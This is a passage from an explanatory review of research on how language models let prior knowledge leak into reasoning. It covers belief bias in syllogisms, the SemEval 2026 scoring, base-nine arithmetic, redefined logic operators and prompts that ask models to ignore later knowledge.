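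In the valid argument with the believable conclusion, some addictive things are cheap and no cigarettes are cheap, so at least one addictive thing is not a cigarette. The valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion has the same form but swaps "cigarettes" and "addictive things", so its conclusion is that at least one cigarette is not addictive.

The invalid argument with the believable conclusion is the easiest to get wrong. Plenty of addictive things are not cigarettes, but the premises don't establish this, because they would still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. The last argument's premises leave open the possibility that every cigarette is addictive.

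### Belief bias in people

Evans and colleagues put their syllogisms into short passages on topics such as police dogs and smoking, and gave them to 24 students. They told the students to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The students accepted these shares of the arguments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
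|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |

The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted. Validity made no difference when the conclusion was believable. One explanation is that people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*.

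The students also explained their answers. Of the 22 who accepted the invalid argument with the believable conclusion, only six mentioned both relevant premises, while 14 brought in irrelevant information. Evans and colleagues interpret some of these explanations as justifications for a decision the student had already made, and others as real reasoning from the premises.

*Debiasing by instruction* (1994) concludes from three experiments that fuller instructions can reduce belief bias in people but not eliminate it. In the first two experiments, the instructions stressed that a conclusion must follow necessarily, but belief still affected the answers, contrary to an earlier result from Newstead and colleagues. The third used elaborate instructions that did not specifically mention logical necessity, and these did reduce the effect of belief.

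### Content effects in 14 models

Language models have shown a similar bias. Dasgupta and colleagues showed in 2022 that large models had human-like content effects when judging syllogisms and on other reasoning tasks, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026). The same group published a later version in 2024, with Lampinen as first author. The models tested are now several generations old.

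Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words such as "blargs", one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Each model judged the resulting 160 arguments under four prompts and three randomness settings.

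The study measured belief bias as the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 31.6 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap of 1.4 points and was right on 98.6% of the conflicting arguments.

Poddar and colleagues counted every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable, so 122 of the 160 conclusions were unbelievable and 38 were believable. As a result, most of the arguments where logic and belief agreed were invalid, and most of those where they conflicted were valid. A model that answered "incorrect" to everything would score about 52 points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, even though believability had no effect on its answers.

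More generally, if a model ignores believability but prefers one of the two answers, the study's counts imply that:

gap = 0.524 × (% of invalid arguments rejected − % of valid arguments accepted)

Putting each model's published accuracy figures into this formula shows how much of its gap a simple preference for one answer could produce:

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Reported gap | Gap from preferring one answer |
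|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | +1.4 | +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | −13.7 | −25 |

Most of Llama 3.3 70B's large gap could come from its tendency to reject arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a much smaller gap, but a tendency to favor one answer explains little of it, so Gemini may be the better example of belief bias. Across all 14 models, such tendencies could account for about 7 points of the 10.8-point gap.

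The small gaps of the top models are easier to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B all had gaps below 2 points and were right at least 99% of the time. A model can't be that accurate on a balanced test if it judges many arguments by how believable their conclusions are.

Models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed from the premises, but the prompt didn't include an instruction to set aside what they knew. "Correct" can also mean "true", and a weak model may have read it that way. The results therefore show how models judge arguments by default, and an instruction to use only the premises might reduce the larger gaps.

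### The SemEval competition and its score

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, set a task in 2026 on judging syllogisms by their logic alone. The training data contained 960 English syllogisms, with roughly 240 for each combination of validity and plausibility. One of them argues that not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals, so all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Teams could enter four subtasks:

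- **Subtask 1:** judge syllogisms in English.
- **Subtask 2:** judge English syllogisms with irrelevant premises mixed in, and pick out the relevant ones.
- **Subtask 3:** judge syllogisms in 12 languages, including Swahili and Telugu.
- **Subtask 4:** judge syllogisms in the same 12 languages with irrelevant premises mixed in, and pick out the relevant ones.

The score for judging validity rewards accuracy and penalises a content effect:

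score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with 95% accuracy scores 95 if it has no content effect, 95 / (1 + ln 2), or 56.1, if the effect is 1 percentage point, and 39.8 if the effect is 3 points. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) entered a system with 96.34% accuracy and an effect of 2.15 points, which scored 44.86. In the subtasks with irrelevant premises, the score uses the average of accuracy and a measure of premise selection instead of accuracy alone.

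This content effect is the average of two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones. Only the first measures the influence of plausibility. A system that is right on 95% of valid arguments and 85% of invalid ones, regardless of their plausibility, would have a content effect of 5 points and a score of only 32.

Akinfaderin and Diallo's results show that this matters in practice. They had five combinations of models and prompts vote on each argument, using Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B. The average accuracies were:

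| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Invalid | 90.2% | 91.9% |

Believability changed accuracy by 0.9 points on average, while validity changed it by 4.9. Most of this system's content effect came from its judging valid arguments more accurately than invalid ones.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, object that the score also punishes bad luck. The test set for Subtask 1 had 191 arguments, or about 48 in each group, so a few random errors can make the groups look different. If a system has the same true accuracy *a* (as a fraction) in every group, and each group has *N* arguments, its expected content effect is about:

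200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

For a system that is 98% accurate, this gives 2.3 points, which reduces its score to about 45. In one team's results on Subtask 3, a single error in 192 answers (99.48% accuracy) lowered the score from 100 to 58.05.

Kartáč and colleagues simulated unbiased systems and compared them with the real entries to Subtask 1. Only four entries had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. The other entries may still be biased, because such a small test could easily miss a real effect of a few points. The ranking is therefore poor evidence about which of two accurate systems is less biased.

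One of Akinfaderin and Diallo's prompts included an invalid argument with a believable conclusion and explicitly pointed out the trap. With Llama 4 Maverick, this prompt produced a content effect of 10.1 points, compared with 3.8 for a prompt with worked examples but no step-by-step reasoning. The warning didn't prevent the effect, though the prompts differed in other ways too. Both figures came from samples of 200 arguments, and by the same formula, an unbiased model with 85% accuracy would show an effect of about 5.7 points on a sample of that size.

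### How models encode validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside ten open models for the source of the bias. They used 1,280 syllogisms built from ten sets of related words, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B judged these shares correctly:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
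|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Their measure of the content effect counts only the advantage a model gets when plausibility favors the right answer. For this model, it is the average of 100 − 60.9 and 98.0 − 67.5, or 34.8 points. Writing a chain of thought first reduced the effect to 9.6 points for this model, and from 21.3 to 1.4 points for Qwen3-14B.

The researchers recorded each model's internal state just before it answered. At each layer, they subtracted the average state when the model answered "invalid" from the average when it answered "valid". This difference is a direction, like the one Minder and colleagues found for choosing between context and memory. They calculated a plausibility direction the same way, using a separate task in which the model judged single statements true or false.

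In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the validity and plausibility directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two other yes-or-no judgments: whether a request was harmless and which of two words was more general. Across models and prompts, content effects were larger when the validity and plausibility directions were more similar.

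Some of that correlation may come from the method. The researchers sorted the syllogisms by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones. A biased model answers "valid" more often when the conclusion is plausible, so its "valid" group contains a larger share of plausible conclusions. The difference between the groups' averages will then partly reflect plausibility, even if the model represents validity and plausibility separately.

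An intervention gives stronger evidence by showing that a shift along the plausibility direction can change judgments of validity. While the model was judging validity, the researchers added or subtracted the plausibility direction, whichever would push against its original answer. At some of the later layers, this flipped a large share of the answers. Doing the same with the validity direction in the true-or-false task had a similar effect.

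Still, "valid" and "true" both express approval of a statement. The intervention worked only in later layers, shortly before the answer, so the shared direction could partly represent general approval rather than a confusion between logic and fact. The harmlessness comparison makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

People, too, are influenced by an argument's logic when they judge whether its conclusion is believable, and by the conclusion's believability when they judge the logic. *Logic, beliefs, and instruction* found that the first effect was larger.

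Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They took the average internal state during the validity task, subtracted the average during the true-or-false task, and added 1.5 times the difference at one layer. This reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 34.8 to 7.2 points, so the model relied much less on plausibility, but its accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. For Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 points. The paper also reports that this model's accuracy rose sharply to 96.70%, but that is exactly its score with a chain of thought, so the figure may be a copying error.

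The overlap between the directions can't fully explain the content effect, because a chain of thought greatly reduced the effect without significantly changing how similar the directions were. The researchers suggest that models may learn the overlap from ordinary writing, where most valid arguments also have true premises, but they didn't test this.

### Logical form or familiar patterns

A model with almost no content effect may be able to work out what follows from any premises, or it may only recognise a few common patterns. It is hard to tell which from syllogisms, because there are so few kinds. Each of a syllogism's three statements has one of four forms ("all", "no", "some" or "some … not"), and the terms can appear in four arrangements. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 kinds, of which 24 are valid.

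A short table is therefore enough to solve them. In *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system for Subtask 1 that identifies each argument's form and looks it up in a list of the 24 valid ones. It scored a perfect 100. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained small text classifiers on computer-generated examples of all 256 forms. They scored 100 on the first three subtasks and reached 89.06% accuracy on Subtask 4.

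In one sense, a lookup table of argument forms reasons from form alone, since replacing "dogs" with "fish" never changes its answer. That is enough for someone who only wants a model to ignore what it knows about dogs. But the table is useless for an argument whose form isn't listed, and the forms of arguments in contracts or scientific papers rarely are.

In the competition data, a model could even score better by recognising the list than by working out what follows. One argument had the premises "no birds are fish" and "every bird is an animal", and the conclusion "some animals are birds". The conclusion follows from the second premise if birds exist. But Kartáč and colleagues found that the data labelled the argument invalid, because a proper syllogism can't mention birds in both premises and the conclusion.

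Nonsense words are a useful but inconclusive check. In Poddar and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism 99.2% of the time, which is good evidence that its answers didn't depend on the subject. Llama 3.2 3B did so 92.1% of the time, but mainly because it rejected nearly every syllogism. A model that had memorised the 24 valid forms would also pass, because the nonsense version keeps the same familiar form as the ordinary one.

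Rewriting an argument in logical notation doesn't necessarily remove its content either. Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3 4B judge syllogisms that they had translated into formulas. Its content effect was 20.2 points, compared with 14.7 on the original sentences. The formulas still used names like "computer" for their terms, so the subject matter was recognizable.

A better test would use arguments that fall outside the 256 kinds. For example:

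- **Valid:** Every mouse chases every cat. Some lions are cats. So every mouse chases some lion.
- **Invalid:** Every mouse chases some cat. Some lions are cats. So every mouse chases some lion.

The valid version works because at least one lion is a cat, and every mouse chases every cat. In the invalid version, the mice might chase only cats that aren't lions. The two arguments differ by one word and have the same absurd conclusion. Neither is a syllogism, because "chases" relates one group of animals to another. A researcher could add matching arguments with believable conclusions, then vary the number of steps and the words for the quantities. Proofs about invented worlds also provide unfamiliar arguments.

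Lower accuracy on these arguments wouldn't by itself show that a model had relied on familiar patterns. Shaikh and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark, Multi-LogiEval, on which models became less accurate as the number of premises and steps grew, but longer arguments are harder for any reasoner. It is more useful to measure whether the content effect returns. If a model shows no effect on ordinary syllogisms but starts accepting believable conclusions and rejecting absurd ones when the form is new, then its earlier success probably depended on knowing the form. If its errors on the new arguments are unrelated to how believable the conclusions are, its reasoning may be limited, but it is at least reasoning from the premises it was given.

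## Carrying a changed fact or rule through several steps

A syllogism takes one step from its premises to its conclusion. In a longer problem, a model has to apply the same premise several times, and at every step it can revert to what it learned in training. It may restate a changed rule correctly but stop applying it halfway through.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" A model can accept this premise just by repeating it, but to stay consistent with it, the model has to answer no and set aside the learned fact that 6 is 2 × 3. If it is then asked for half of 6, it will probably use that fact again and contradict the premise.

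The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If a model had a 95% chance of applying a changed rule correctly at each step, and the steps were independent, it would complete ten steps without an error about 60% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a line that uses the old rule becomes part of the text the model reasons from.

### A sum in base nine

Base nine uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when its total reaches nine instead of ten. Here is how to add 27 and 65:

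1. Add the right-hand digits. Seven and five make twelve.
2. Twelve is one nine and three ones, so write 3 and carry 1. This is where the decimal habit could first intrude, because in base ten you would write 2 and carry 1.
3. Add the left-hand digits and the carried 1. Two, six and one make nine.
4. Nine is one nine and no ones, so write 0 and carry 1. The decimal habit here is to write 9, a digit that base nine doesn't have.
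5. Write the carried 1 on the left. The answer is 103.

A model that uses the decimal rule throughout gets 92. A model that uses it only at step 2 gets 102, and one that uses it only at step 4 gets 93, so a wrong answer can show where the model went back to the old rule.

The model has to drop only one learned rule, about when to carry, and keep the rest of its arithmetic.

### Altered versions of familiar tasks

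Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on 11 familiar tasks and on versions with one rule or condition changed. They also checked whether the models had understood the change by asking a much simpler question under the same rule. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, got these results when told to think step by step:

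| Task | Ordinary version | Altered version | Check on the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base nine instead of ten | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program does, with list positions numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task. GPT-4 could usually apply a changed rule to a simple question but often failed when the task needed several steps. Thinking step by step didn't reliably help, and it raised GPT-4's accuracy in base nine from 23.4% to 38.6% but lowered it in base eight from 82.3% to 60.2%.

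These results are now mainly of historical interest. In a small test reported in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a non-decimal base.

Smaller models still make mistakes on such sums, often because they can follow the rule but don't do so reliably. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models sums in base seven, with the carrying rule in the prompt, and let them try each one 32 times. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8% of three-digit additions on its first try, but 98% at least once in 32 tries. Such a sum has hundreds of possible answers, so luck can't explain the 98%.

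Multiplication in base seven was much harder. On average, the models never solved 40% of the problems, which used numbers of up to ten digits. Liu and colleagues didn't count how many wrong answers came from applying the decimal rule, so their results don't show how much of the failure was due to outside knowledge.

### Several new facts in one problem

A changed fact can also get lost in ordinary work, such as writing a program for a new version of a software library. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, built a test called TRACK for such cases. It has 500 problems in each of three settings:

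- **Wiki:** questions that link several facts, such as where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. A model may still believe that Rishi Sunak is prime minister, when the right answer depends on Keir Starmer.
- **Code:** programming problems that require particular library functions. A model may remember a function that the library's developers have since replaced.
- **Mathematics:** problems that require particular intermediate results. To find the area of a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6, for example, a model needs the height, which is 4. It may get this step wrong.

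The researchers broke each problem into the facts it needed, about four or five on average, and asked each model about every fact ten times. They counted a fact as unknown to a model if the model's most common answer was wrong. They then compared each model's performance on the whole problem with and without those unknown facts in the prompt.

This procedure counts a model's lack of knowledge as a conflict with the new fact. A model that gives ten different wrong answers has no settled answer for the new fact to contradict. Many of the wiki facts may also be more recent than the models' training data.

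The strictest score required a correct final answer and written reasoning that included every necessary fact. These are some of the scores without and then with the unknown facts:

| Model | Wiki | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5% → 13.1% | 18.7% → 18.1% | 34.8% → 33.4% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% → 83.6% | 17.4% → 18.3% | 48.3% → 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% → 70.8% | 35.9% → 36.8% | 79.3% → 86.4% |

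Putting the facts in the prompt greatly helped the Qwen and GPT models on the wiki questions but barely helped the Llama models. Gains in code and mathematics were small for nearly every model. One likely reason is that the models had already learned more of the facts in those two settings, so the prompt added less new information.

Feng and colleagues emphasise that supplying correct facts can make a model do worse than supplying none, but their evidence is weaker than their emphasis suggests. When they simply added the facts to the prompt, the strict score fell by at most 1.6 points, well within the margin of error.

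The clear drops came when the researchers also changed how the model worked. When Qwen-3 1.7B received the facts and thought for longer, its strict score in mathematics fell from 48.3% to 7.1%, though its share of correct final answers rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. The strict score fell because the model's written reasoning included all the necessary facts only 19.3% of the time.

Another method, MeLLo, had models split each question into parts and look up the new facts in an external memory. With MeLLo, Llama-3.2 11B's share of correct final answers in mathematics fell from 40.4% to 23.4%. The splitting and lookup could have caused this drop just as easily as the new facts.

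Irrelevant facts lowered scores more. When the prompt contained the unknown facts for 500 questions instead of one, Qwen-3 1.7B's strict score on the wiki questions fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%.

Feng and colleagues also separated failures to take in a fact from failures to reason well with it. They looked for the first necessary fact missing from each model's written reasoning. These first missing facts made up 7.9% to 14.6% of all facts, depending on the setting. Facts missing later in the same problem made up another 7.6% to 32.2%. The researchers attribute these later gaps to the first one, but they counted every later gap this way, whatever its cause.

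The clearest cases of bad reasoning with good facts came from code. The reasoning model o4-mini included every necessary fact in 77.0% of the programming problems, but it both included the facts and produced a working program in only 40.6% of them. It therefore failed in nearly half of the cases where it had the right facts. These failures need not involve outside knowledge, because a programmer can know every function in a library and still write a program with a bug.

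### Familiar signs with new meanings

A user can also change the meaning of a familiar symbol, as exam questions and hardware manuals sometimes do. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short problems about logic and digital circuits, some of which redefined a standard operator. Normally, each letter in such problems is true (1) or false (0), AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A".

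One problem redefines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. With the usual meaning of AB, the answer is B, because the expression is true exactly when B is true. With the new meaning, it becomes:

(A + B) + (A′ + B) = A + A′ + B = 1

The answer is 1 because either A or "not A" must be true. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition, but ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B. Claude failed a different problem that redefined a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, to output 1 only when both inputs are 1. It rejected the new definition and used the standard one.

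On the problems with redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT each scored 85.7% and Gemini scored 71.4%. These percentages imply that there were only seven problems, so Claude and ChatGPT each missed one and Gemini missed two. The misses show that strong models sometimes revert to a standard meaning, but seven problems are too few to estimate how often.

The wording may also have mattered. The paper describes the first redefinition both as "AB is defined as A+B" and as the equation "AB = A + B". A model could reasonably read the equation as a claim about the ordinary AB, in which case B would be the right answer.

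### Changing one fact and keeping the others

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The expected answer is Italy. To get it, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still remember that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

A strict context-only instruction would not suit this question. The prompt doesn't include the tower's location, so a model that used only the prompt would have to abstain. Many requests that begin "suppose that" also require outside knowledge. A company that asks how a higher sales tax would affect its prices wants the model to change the tax rate but still use everything else it knows about business.

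The model also has to work out which other facts should change. If Paris were in Spain, its people would probably speak Spanish, because a city's language usually depends on its country. But if New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France. Readers of fiction similarly decide which real-world facts hold in a story.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, with four kinds of premise:

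| Premise | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge: excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new: excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge: excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
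| Irrelevant: fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the models did no better than chance when the premise contradicted what they knew. If the learned answer was always wrong, a model that always gave it would score close to zero, so a chance-level score doesn't mean that the models always ignored the premise. The researchers describe answers that switched between stored facts and the premise.

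Some of the questions also have debatable answers. Someone could accept that rain makes deserts expand and still think that too much rain kills cacti. One version of the prompt also told the models to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context". The study therefore measures how well models combine a premise with stored knowledge, not whether they obey an instruction to ignore that knowledge.

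Training on 160 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy to about 90% when the premise added something new, but helped only slightly when the premise contradicted stored knowledge. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models on an invented set of facts and then on questions with changed premises. These models learned to repeat whatever the premise named. When asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, a model using this shortcut would correctly answer Italy if the premise moved Paris to Italy, but would wrongly answer Canada if the premise moved New York to Canada. A test without irrelevant premises would not reveal this mistake.

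### Telling difficulty from leakage

Poor results on altered tasks don't prove that old knowledge got in the way. Base-nine sums are rare in ordinary text, so a model has had little practice with them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the answers also have more digits on average, which may make the sums slightly harder.

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten, so practice clearly matters. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base nine rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. The examples could have either taught GPT-4 the procedure or reminded it not to use the decimal rule, and the improvement doesn't show which.

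The wrong answers are more informative. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 added 411 and 421200 in base five and answered 422211. The correct answer is 422111, and the decimal rule gives 421611. DeepSeek-V3 carried correctly but wrote one wrong digit, which looks like an ordinary slip. If most of a model's errors matched the decimal answer instead, that would be good evidence that it was using outside knowledge.

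Lin and colleagues try to separate a model's skill from how it handles a changed premise. They have the model answer a question, change the premise and answer again, then undo the change and answer a third time. The first and third answers should match, even if both are wrong. But a model that ignored both changes or copied its first answer would also pass, so the test needs to check the second answer too.

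A more direct control is to give the same rule to a familiar sign and to an invented one. Here are made-up results for the logic problems, where # is a sign with no standard meaning in this algebra:

| | The sign means "and" | The sign means "or" |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 98% | 60% |
| A # B | 95% | 92% |

Changing the meaning from "and" to "or" lowers the score by 38 points with the familiar sign but only 3 with the invented one. "Or" is therefore not much harder than "and", and the other 35 points of the drop come from the usual meaning of AB.

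Researchers could do the same for base nine by replacing the digits with nine invented symbols. The symbols would make the sums harder to read, so if a model did better with them than with ordinary digits, its habit of calculating in base ten would probably explain its errors with ordinary digits. If it did worse, the result would be ambiguous, because the unfamiliar symbols could have caused the errors.

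## Pretending not to know

A prompt that redefines AB or moves Paris to Italy gives the model a replacement for what it learned. A forecaster who asks about a past election has no replacement for the result and can only tell the model to reason as if it had never learned it, an approach researchers call simulated ignorance.

A model told to ignore a result it knows can fail by stating the result outright. It can also leave the result out but still give an estimate that the result has pushed in the right direction, and nobody could detect that influence from a single reply.

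### Hindsight in people

People also find it hard to ignore what they know. Fischhoff (2003, reprinting a 1975 paper), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Others read the same passage with an extra sentence, usually false, stating that one of the outcomes had happened.

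Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points on average, an effect called hindsight bias. Knowing the outcome also changed how students read the passage. Students who believed the British had won rated the importance of the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students who didn't know the outcome.

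Fischhoff then gave outcomes to 80 other students and told them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. The effect shrank only from 10.8 points to 9.2. When students who knew an outcome guessed the answers of students who didn't, the effect was 8.7 points. The results varied between passages, though. With the Gurkha passage, the effect was only about 1 point when students were told to ignore the outcome, and Fischhoff could see no reason for this except chance.

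Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online replication record, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants. People may also be better at setting aside a known outcome if they have to give judgments both with and without hindsight. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome initially gave it a probability of 58.9%. When the researchers then asked for a judgment made without hindsight, they lowered it to 49.2%, a drop about as large as the usual bias.

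Hindsight bias resembles a broader effect, the curse of knowledge, in which people who know more than someone else can't fully ignore it when they estimate what that person thinks. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, had business students predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies. They then showed other students the true earnings and paid them for guessing the first group's average prediction accurately. They measured the bias as:

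w = (guess − average prediction) / (true earnings − average prediction)

If the first group predicted $3 a share on average and the true figure was $4, a guess of $3.50 would give a *w* of 0.5. Someone who ignored the true figure completely would have a *w* of 0. On average, the guesses leaned toward the true earnings despite the payments. Revealing the first group's prediction after each guess didn't reduce this bias, but trading in an experimental market cut it by about half.

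The curse of knowledge can also be weak. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, asked adults where a girl would look for a violin that her sister had moved while the girl was out of the room. Across seven experiments, knowing the violin's new location affected the answers less than half as much as in a well-known earlier study.

### Setting a model's knowledge back to an earlier date

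Gao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), told models that their memory ended on a certain date and that they must "assume you have never learned" anything later. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o on three kinds of question:

| What the model must ignore | Example | Answer before the cutoff | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
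| A later meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | What year are the Tokyo Olympics? (2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

The Olympics question is harder than it looks. In 2018, the Games were due to take place in 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed them until 2021. A model that has learned this has to:

1. Notice that the date 2021 depends on the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention.
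2. Recognise that the pandemic began after 2018, and set aside the date as well as the pandemic.
3. Work out the answer from what people knew in 2018. The previous Summer Games were in 2016 and they normally take place every four years, so the answer is 2020.

A model could deny all knowledge of the pandemic when asked about it directly and still answer 2021.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one question, someone in 2015 has to predict whether EU citizens will still be able to work freely in the UK in 2021, and the expected answer is yes. But by 2015 the British government had promised a referendum on leaving the EU, so a careful forecaster would have been less sure.

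The scoring may also make the models look worse than they are. Gao and colleagues counted a success only if the instruction changed the model's answer, so a model that answered 2020 without the instruction couldn't succeed. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same instruction but kept only questions that all the models it tested answered correctly without it. GPT-4o changed its answer on 56.7% of the questions about consequences, compared with 14.4% in the earlier study.

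Reasoning models did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 48% to 72% of them, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded on 13% to 20%. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning needed to trace causes and effects. The reasoning models had no consistent advantage on word meanings.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step doesn't produce the same benefit. When Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to do this, its success rate on consequences fell from 56.7% to 28.6%. They suggest that the steps bring up facts from after the cutoff. If a model writes that the Games were postponed, for example, the text it answers from then includes that fact.

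They had more success with prompts that make the model write just one short sentence before answering. In one version, the model states its cutoff date. In another, it recalls relevant facts from before the cutoff, along with their years. On a stricter score, which requires the correct answer for the cutoff date and not just a changed one, the results for consequences were:

| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
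|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Think step by step | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| State the cutoff | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Recall dated facts | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| State the cutoff, then recall dated facts | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. Stating the cutoff and recalling dated facts raised its average score from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the test needed some events from before the cutoff, because the correct answer was always no and a model that gave only that answer would have scored 100%.

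### Forecasting questions with known outcomes

Forecasts are a harder test of simulated ignorance, because the model has to give a probability unaffected by what it knows. The nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* answered up to 201 questions about events before all their training cutoffs and 276 about events after them. (These add up to 477, though the paper also gives the total as 470.) The researchers used four prompts, which asked for a direct answer or a chain of thought, with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023.

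They measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here *p* is the predicted probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives an event a 90% chance, its score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

With the instruction in the prompt, the researchers calculated:

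gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions

If the instruction worked and the two sets of questions were equally hard, the gap would be about zero.

The instruction made the models' forecasts of earlier events worse, as it should, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to ignore, but they didn't measure how much coverage each event had.

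A chain of thought narrowed the gap when the prompt had no cutoff. With the cutoff, it made little difference.

### Whether the later questions were harder

Questions about the last three months of 2024 provide the strongest evidence that the later questions were not simply harder to predict. Those months fell within the training period of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better.

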